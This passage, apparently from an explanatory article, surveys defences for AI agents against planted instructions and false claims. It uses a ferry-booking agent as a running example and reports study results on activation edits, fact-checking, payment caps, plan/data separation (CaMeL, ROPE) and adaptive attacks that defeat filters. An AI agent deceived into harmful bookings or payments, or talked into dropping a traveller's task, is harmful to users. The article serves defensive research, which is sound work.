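| At a random position | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The edit cut attack success by 50 to 56 percentage points at the two effective positions, but changed it by only about one point at a random position. The models still scored about 95% on normal tasks. The position just before the action is more practical, because a developer always knows where it is but usually doesn't know which text an attacker planted.

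One edit may not be enough in a long task. In Qwen runs with at least three steps, attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time when the researchers edited a single position at layer 20 and 84.1% of the time when they edited one at layer 24. Across runs of all lengths, the single edit at layer 24 left the success rate at 54.2%, while editing the whole tool output at that layer lowered it to 32.3%. The planted text stays in the context, so later layers may be able to use it again.

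The benefit was also smaller in larger tests. The edit lowered Qwen's rate from 34.6% to 21.2% across 240 Slack runs and from 31.2% to 18.8% across 240 office runs. A direction learned from one kind of source had little effect on another. Against attacks that adapted to the defence, the edit didn't help Llama (26.3% without it and 27.4% with it). Only a developer with access to the model's internal states can use the method.

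Yu and colleagues tested planted commands, not false claims. Their evidence suggests that models internally represent whether text is an instruction or data. The closure notice is data, so a model could correctly classify it as data and still believe it.

### Checking the claim

The agent needs evidence about the ferry to resist the notice itself. Schlichtkrull tested how much such evidence helps by adding two kinds of text to the 60 misleading documents: a sentence refuting the document's claim and a critical assessment of its source. The table gives the simple average of the published rates for the 19 models. In the first row, this is slightly below the paper's own average of 88.6%.

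| Extra information | Misleading documents passed on to the user |
|---|---:|
| None | 87.7% |
| Refutation of the claim | 39.0% |
| Warning about the source | 15.0% |
| Both | 4.7% |

These are very large reductions, but Schlichtkrull wrote the checks, and every one was right. An agent on its own has to find the evidence and judge it. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checking systems correctly assess only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. Suppose a refutation arrived for 62.5% of false documents and the agent got no help with the rest. The share passed on would be

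0.625 × 39.0% + 0.375 × 87.7% ≈ 57%.

This could be optimistic, because a mistaken check might reassure the agent that a false claim was true. The experiment also included no honest documents, so it can't show how often a warning would make an agent reject an accurate claim.

Each check requires extra searches and model calls, which slow the agent down. Schlichtkrull therefore proposes deciding first which claims are worth checking, based on what is at stake and how certain the agent already is. For example, the ferry agent should check a claim that would make it cancel a trip, but not one about the colour of the boat. The agent could also consult earlier fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur.

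Urgent claims are harder to verify. Schlichtkrull gives the example of charity appeals after a disaster, when users may want an agent to donate before reliable evidence is online. Similarly, an agent may find no confirmation of a true notice that a pier closed an hour ago.

A second source adds little if it copied the first. If two travel sites each wrongly report a closure one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. If both copy the harbour's website, both will be wrong one time in ten, so their agreement gives the agent almost no extra evidence. Schlichtkrull warns that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together, and that attackers can plant false material where a fact-checker looks. The ferry operator's booking system is therefore better evidence than several sites repeating the same notice.

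If the agent does find that two sources disagree, it should tell the traveller, because silent recovery leaves the false notice unreported.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that developers should assume some manipulation will succeed. In its view, recognising a well-developed attack is as hard as recognising a lie, and a filter often lacks the context to do it. The company compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to that worker, so the employer uses separate systems to flag suspicious messages and caps the refunds, which limits the losses even when the worker believes a lie.

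The same post describes source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a *source* (a way to influence the system) and a *sink* (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances). For the ferry agent, a web page is a source and the payment tool is a sink. The developer can't ensure that every page is truthful but can control payments, for example by setting a maximum price or requiring the traveller's approval for a new payee.

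OpenAI applies this approach in ChatGPT with a safeguard named Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Safe Url then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says that most attacks of this kind already fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is for the ones that don't. OpenAI argues for this design, but its post gives no success rates with and without the safeguard, so readers can't tell from it how well the design works.

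A cap on payments still applies when a false claim has persuaded the agent, because it doesn't depend on why the agent wants to pay. But it covers only harmful actions. If a notice persuades the agent not to book a traveller's boat, the cap has no effect and the traveller misses the boat. A developer could also require the agent to get approval before abandoning the task, and have it show the traveller the notice first.

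Asking the user for approval can also fail. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents that asked the user before running commands. The agents' explanations relied on the false data, which made a harmful action look safe. If the ferry agent asks, "The route is closed, so shall I book a flight?", a traveller who trusts it will probably agree. A more useful request would name the page that reported the closure and mention that the operator's timetable still lists the sailing.

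### Separating the plan from the data

A stricter design fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. A planning model receives only the traveller's request and writes a plan, such as "look up Saturday's sailings, choose the morning one, book two places". A second model reads the web pages and fills in missing details, such as the departure time, but it can't call any tools. An instruction on a web page therefore can't add a step to the plan.

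But a false value can still fill one of the blanks. If the plan includes "check whether the route is open", the second model may read the notice and return "no". The planning model never receives the notice, but it acts on the answer. Choi and colleagues found this weakness in practice. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against GPT-5.2 with any of the defences they tested, but disguised false data succeeded 22.2% to 50.0% of the time against every defence but one, including designs that fixed the plan in advance or kept outside text away from the planning model.

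The exception was the strict version of CaMeL, which stopped all 108. CaMeL labels each value with its origin and keeps the label as the value moves through the program. A rule can then block, for instance, an account number from a web page from ever reaching the payment tool. The strict version also tracks *implicit flows*, where outside data affects a decision without being part of the result. If the agent books a flight because a page said the ferry was closed, ordinary tracking could miss the connection, since the booking may contain no text from that page.

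Knowing where a value came from isn't enough to decide whether to use it. A rule against any booking that depends on a web page would block bookings based on the false notice, but also those based on the real timetable. Developers have to write rules that allow one and not the other, which is difficult when an agent uses many tools. This helps explain why CaMeL reduced normal task scores so sharply in the red-team tests. Ma and colleagues likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced normal performance the most on four of their five models.

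Other designs give up some of that protection for better performance. *ROPE* (2026) also enforces rules about where values come from, allowing a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it traces back to the user, according to Ma and colleagues, who include most of ROPE's developers. Progent restricts which tool calls the agent can make. In their tests, ROPE and Progent each lowered normal task completion by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against a plan, lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

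### When attackers adapt

A defence that blocks every known attack may only be recognising familiar wording. To test this, Ma and colleagues let an attacker revise planted instructions after seeing which ones worked, but did not tell it which defence was in use. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
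| PIGuard | Filters outside text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters outside text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters outside text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked the fixed attack every time but let more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeed. PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced normal task completion by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text the agent needed. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which limit the agent's actions, were more effective. They kept attack success at or below 11% in every group of tasks, no matter how much of the task the user had left to outside text.

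The researchers argue that new wording can't defeat ROPE or CaMeL if the rules are correct, because those systems track the source of information rather than its wording. This is convincing up to a point, but the main results come from older or smaller models, and an independent test of ROPE would be more persuasive. A stronger attacker could also do more damage to the other defences. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who fully understood the defence and had access to the model's weights pushed success rates back above 90% against many published defences.

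These tests used planted instructions, but an attacker who uses a false claim may not need the agent to break any rules. Suppose a rival operator posts the closure notice to win bookings for its own boat. The agent uses its normal booking tool, stays within the traveller's budget, books the right day and pays a legitimate company. A payment limit would not block that booking. Requiring the agent to confirm a closure with the ferry operator before changing the plan would better protect the traveller.
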